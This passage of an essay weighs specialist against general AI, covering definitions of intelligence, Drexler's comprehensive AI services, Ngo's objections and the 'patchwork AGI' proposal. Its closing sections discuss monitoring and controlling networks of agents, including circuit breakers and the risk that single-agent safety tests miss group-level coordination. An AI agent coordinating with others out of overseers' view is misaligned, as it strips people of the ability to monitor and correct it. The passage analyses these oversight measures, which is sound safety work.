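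B can do proofs, but someone who watched B write programs all day might conclude otherwise. If B were replaced by C, who also writes 8 programs a day but can't do any proofs, the arrangement and the output would stay the same. The Specialization Index, computed from how they spend their time, is 1 for both B and C, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

The same thing happens when A and B compete for pay. If a proof and a program each pay \$100, B can earn \$800 a day from programs or \$200 from proofs, so B writes programs. If the price of a proof rose above \$400, B would specialize in proofs instead, with no change in ability.

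Comparative advantage doesn't explain why identical learners would divide the work. Two people who can each do 10 proofs or 10 programs a day will complete 20 tasks however they split them. They need another reason to specialize, such as the time lost switching tasks. If switching takes a tenth of the day, two people who each do both jobs produce 9 proofs and 9 programs between them, while two who each stick to one job produce 10 of each. Competition can also give learners a reason to specialize, by making a crowded niche less rewarding.

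A learner's behavior under competition is therefore only weak evidence of what it could learn. It is still some evidence, because years of doing one job can leave someone less able to learn another. To test this directly, researchers could take a specialist out of the competition, give it data from a niche it had neglected, and compare its progress with a newcomer's. If the specialist learned more slowly, competition would have narrowed its ability to learn as well as its behavior.

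The earlier experiments offer some clues about how such a test would turn out. Without the bonus, a NichePopulation learner that has never won in falling markets has the same beliefs about them as a new learner, so specializing elsewhere has not made it any worse at handling them. The overspecialized platforms that Narang and colleagues studied recovered most of their lost accuracy once they could train on their rivals' answers. But a network module like Béna and Goodman's smallest ones, which were too small to recognize two digits, would stay limited whatever data it received.

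### Four definitions of the goal

Whether a specialist can count as generally intelligent depends on the definition. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a score that adds up how well an agent $\pi$ would do in every computable environment $\mu$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

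Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. An agent that gets all of the reward in the simplest one and none in the others scores 1/8, or 0.125. An agent that gets half the reward in all three scores about 0.079. So even on this scale, a specialist can beat a generalist if its specialty is simple enough.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. This is a good objection to perfection as a goal, but a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. A more serious practical problem is that nobody can calculate the full score, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can compute $K$ for all of them.

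Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge, how much experience it needed and how far it had to generalize. If one program masters a new game in 20 rounds and another needs 20 million, the first is more intelligent by this measure, provided nobody had built the game's strategy into it. As Krakauer explains, Chollet argued that a developer can make a system skilled with enough training data, so a high benchmark score needn't imply any general reasoning ability.

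In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and capable in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They based this definition on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists use to classify mental abilities. A system with large gaps in its abilities fails this definition, but one that has the abilities can pass even if it rarely uses them, so B would get some credit for proofs.

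LeCun's SAI, like Chollet's definition, is about learning, but it measures how fast a system learns. Suppose system X can do 50 jobs as well as an educated adult but needs a year to learn another, while system Y can do only one job but could learn any other in a day. X comes closer to Hendrycks's definition, and Y comes closer to SAI. Yet Y might spend years doing a single job because it pays best, and would then look like a pure specialist to an observer.

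Y doesn't need much memory, either. Even with room for only ten skills at a time, it can do any of a thousand jobs at a day's notice by replacing an old skill with a new one. A system whose limited capacity makes it narrow at any given moment can therefore still be very general over a year.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the assumption that AI progresses along a line from narrow systems to human-level generality and then to superintelligence. It builds on Susan Schneider's concept of "savant" AI, which far exceeds people in some areas and falls far short of them in others. Such uneven abilities make it difficult to rank systems from narrow to general, because when two systems are compared, neither may be ahead in every respect.

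### How would anyone measure SAI?

Goldfeder and colleagues consider it an advantage of SAI that researchers can measure speed of adaptation. But measuring speed requires a target level of performance. Suppose one learner reaches 70% accuracy on a task in an hour and never gets past 80%, while another takes ten hours to reach 70% and reaches 95% after twenty. The first is ten times as fast if the target is 70%, but it never reaches a target of 90%.

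A fair measure would also have to hold the hardware constant and account for prior knowledge. Otherwise a company could make its system adapt faster just by buying more chips or by training it in advance on tasks resembling the test. Chollet's definition explicitly accounts for prior knowledge and experience. Goldfeder and colleagues mention realistic resource limits, but their metric measures only speed.

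The choice of tasks also matters. They want SAI to cover tasks that people can't do, as long as those tasks have utility, but they leave utility undefined and call its exact definition largely separate from their argument. It can't be entirely separate, because a system that learns chemistry quickly and music slowly will score well or badly depending on how much each counts. They fault OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, because testing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks. Testing whether a system can learn to outperform people at anything people do has much the same problem, although a random sample of tasks would help with both.

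Published criticism of the proposal has been mild so far. *Immediate Thoughts*, a response on Natnael Getahun's blog, agrees that AI should embrace specialization, but adds that it would be just as true to say AI should embrace generalization. This is a fair point about SAI in particular, because a system that can quickly learn any useful task needs knowledge that carries over between tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves recommend learning "generic knowledge" from unlabeled data.

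### What is left of the disagreement?

LeCun and Hassabis agree about a good deal once their terms are defined. Neither thinks people have universal intelligence, and both accept that a finite system has to specialize to some degree. Hassabis calls brains extremely general. Goldfeder and colleagues write that people are capable of "accomplishing or quickly learning a wide range of incredible things", but they refuse to call this ability general.

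They expect the objection that this is only semantics. They answer that words matter when they name a whole field's goal, because researchers who think of people as general may settle for imitating people. That is a reasonable worry about definitions that stop at human level, but a weaker reason to avoid the word "general", since a researcher could just as well aim for a system more general than a person.

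One factual disagreement remains, and competition between learners has no bearing on it. Goldfeder and colleagues think people adapt well only within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for, while Hassabis points to science and airliners as evidence of a much wider range. Researchers could study this by measuring how quickly people learn tasks that are less and less like anything their ancestors did. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, though bats are far better at it. This suggests that human ability fades gradually outside its usual range instead of ending abruptly.

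If competition produces specialists, that has some bearing on which AI systems to build. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that markets, like natural selection, eliminate whatever performs too poorly, so AI models that are too costly or inaccurate in the areas that matter will lose to models better suited to those areas. They recommend building the strongest possible specialists and combining them into larger systems where necessary. But markets favor whatever customers choose, and so far customers have mostly chosen general-purpose models.

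### Generality as a collection of services

A combination of specialists could be general even if none of its members is. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed this idea years before the LeCun–Hassabis exchange. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each do a bounded job, such as translating text or designing aircraft. In an earlier EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

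Drexler starts from the difference between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems. In people the two abilities are closely connected, but AI developers routinely separate them. They can train a system and then release a product that no longer learns.

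Drexler treats general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities. A group of AI services could have this ability if some of them specialized in designing, training and testing other services. If a customer needed a service that didn't exist, the group would build it. No single system would need to be good at everything, and Drexler argues that none could be, however good its learning method, because time, information and resources are limited.

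He also shows that a narrow job can require broad knowledge. Translation just turns one text into another, but a translator may need to understand psychology to translate a novel and chemistry to translate a patent. A translation service could therefore know more than any person and still only translate, which is another reason not to assume that a system with a narrow role has a narrow mind.

After discussing the idea with Drexler, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised several objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought it plausible that separate services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, but he doubted that services could keep up with a unified system in the long run.

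Ngo thought that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the comments. He accepted that an AI might have separate modules, but he expected modules that learn their own roles to outperform ones whose roles people have to specify or understand.

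He also argued that people use the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. If a legal service and a medical service both need to read, reason and plan, it may be cheaper to build those abilities once. A combined system that could learn new jobs quickly without retraining would be cheaper still, and it would be an AGI in the usual sense.

The success of general-purpose language models since 2019 supports this last argument, but it doesn't refute Drexler's whole picture. A company can sell a coding agent and a customer-service agent as bounded services even though both run on the same general model. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a follow-up to Drexler's report, applies the services idea to large language models and still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

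Ngo's other main objection was that coordinating the services probably requires a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans. An overseer would have to choose which services to use for a new task and combine their work, and it might be the kind of general agent that Drexler hoped to make unnecessary. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services as well, which again raises the question of whether such work can be divided without losing too much.

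Whether competition produces specialists matters for safety. Drexler argued that a stable system with a bounded task is easier to test and control than an agent that keeps modifying itself. Ngo replied that services powerful enough to be competitive would be harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones would be harder to combine into a competitive system.

### A patchwork of agents

In December 2025, the same month as the exchange between LeCun and Hassabis, researchers at Hassabis's company published a related idea. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of AI agents that have complementary skills but are not individually AGIs. Drexler was mostly describing services that people would develop for particular purposes. Tomašev and colleagues are more concerned that a general system could emerge unplanned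 as agents from different companies trade and share work.

One example is a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third runs code to analyze trends. A coordinating agent assigns the work and writes the summary. None of these agents could have produced the report alone.

The economic case for specialists is that the best general models are too expensive for most tasks. Suppose a general model costs \$1 per task and can do everything, while a specialist costs 5 cents and can do 80% of the tasks. If a company sends every task to the specialist first and passes its failures to the general model, 100 tasks cost \$25 instead of \$100. But the company has to check the specialist's answers to find the failures, and if checking each answer costs 75 cents or more, using the specialist saves nothing.

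Finding the right specialist in advance is just as important. The NichePopulation program picked its winner after seeing all eight results, which no real customer can do. If competition produces specialists, it supplies the parts of a patchwork, but the patchwork also needs a way to match each task with the right part. Li suggests that competition can substitute for communication. It might do so while the learners are specializing, but agents writing a report together still have to exchange information.

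Each exchange between specialists can also introduce a mistake. Goldfeder and colleagues criticize language models on the grounds that small errors accumulate as they write, citing a lecture in which LeCun gave the chance of a fully correct answer as $(1-e)^n$, where $e$ is the chance of an error at each of $n$ steps. By the same formula, a chain of ten specialists that are each right 95% of the time completes only 60% of its jobs correctly. Reviewers who caught and fixed half the errors would raise this to 78%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a single uncorrected error ruins the result, so it underestimates the success rate on jobs with good checks, whether a single model or a chain of specialists does them.

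The agents in the financial example differ mainly in their tools. One can search, another can read documents and a third can run code, so a single agent with all three tools might write the whole report. Tomašev and colleagues also based their case partly on the limits of individual agents, noting that most models couldn't complete software tasks that take a person three hours. By late 2026, the best agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which weakens the case for a group. A fair comparison would give one agent every tool and the same total computation as the team.

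Even so, better agents might divide their work more, in which case specialization would not be a sign of limited ability. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a theoretical study, examines agents that get in one another's way when they do the same thing, such as editing the same code. They benefit from taking different roles, such as coder and reviewer, and do so without anyone assigning the roles. In this model, crude agents can sustain only a simple division of work like this, while more capable agents can sustain something closer to an organization.

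*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that groups made up entirely of AGIs could form fully automated companies, delegate tasks to one another and together become far more capable than any single member. If so, a society of general intelligences could look from the outside like a society of specialists.

It may be hard to tell when a patchwork has become general. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They concede that there may be no clear point at which a group qualifies, and that human helpers complicate the definition, because a group that can ask people for help could easily do everything people can. They would still call a group that hires people for narrow jobs a patchwork AGI, but only in a weaker sense, and only if the AI agents set the goals and coordinate the work.

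Safety tests that examine one agent at a time could completely miss a change in the group. In the model of role differentiation, a group can suddenly begin to coordinate because its communication improves, even though the individual agents haven't changed. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to monitor the network as well as its members, for example by looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They also propose automatic "circuit breakers" that slow or halt trading between agents when activity rises abnormally fast. They think a market of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can observe and regulate transactions more easily than the inner workings of a neural network. This advantage depends on the agents trading where people can observe them.
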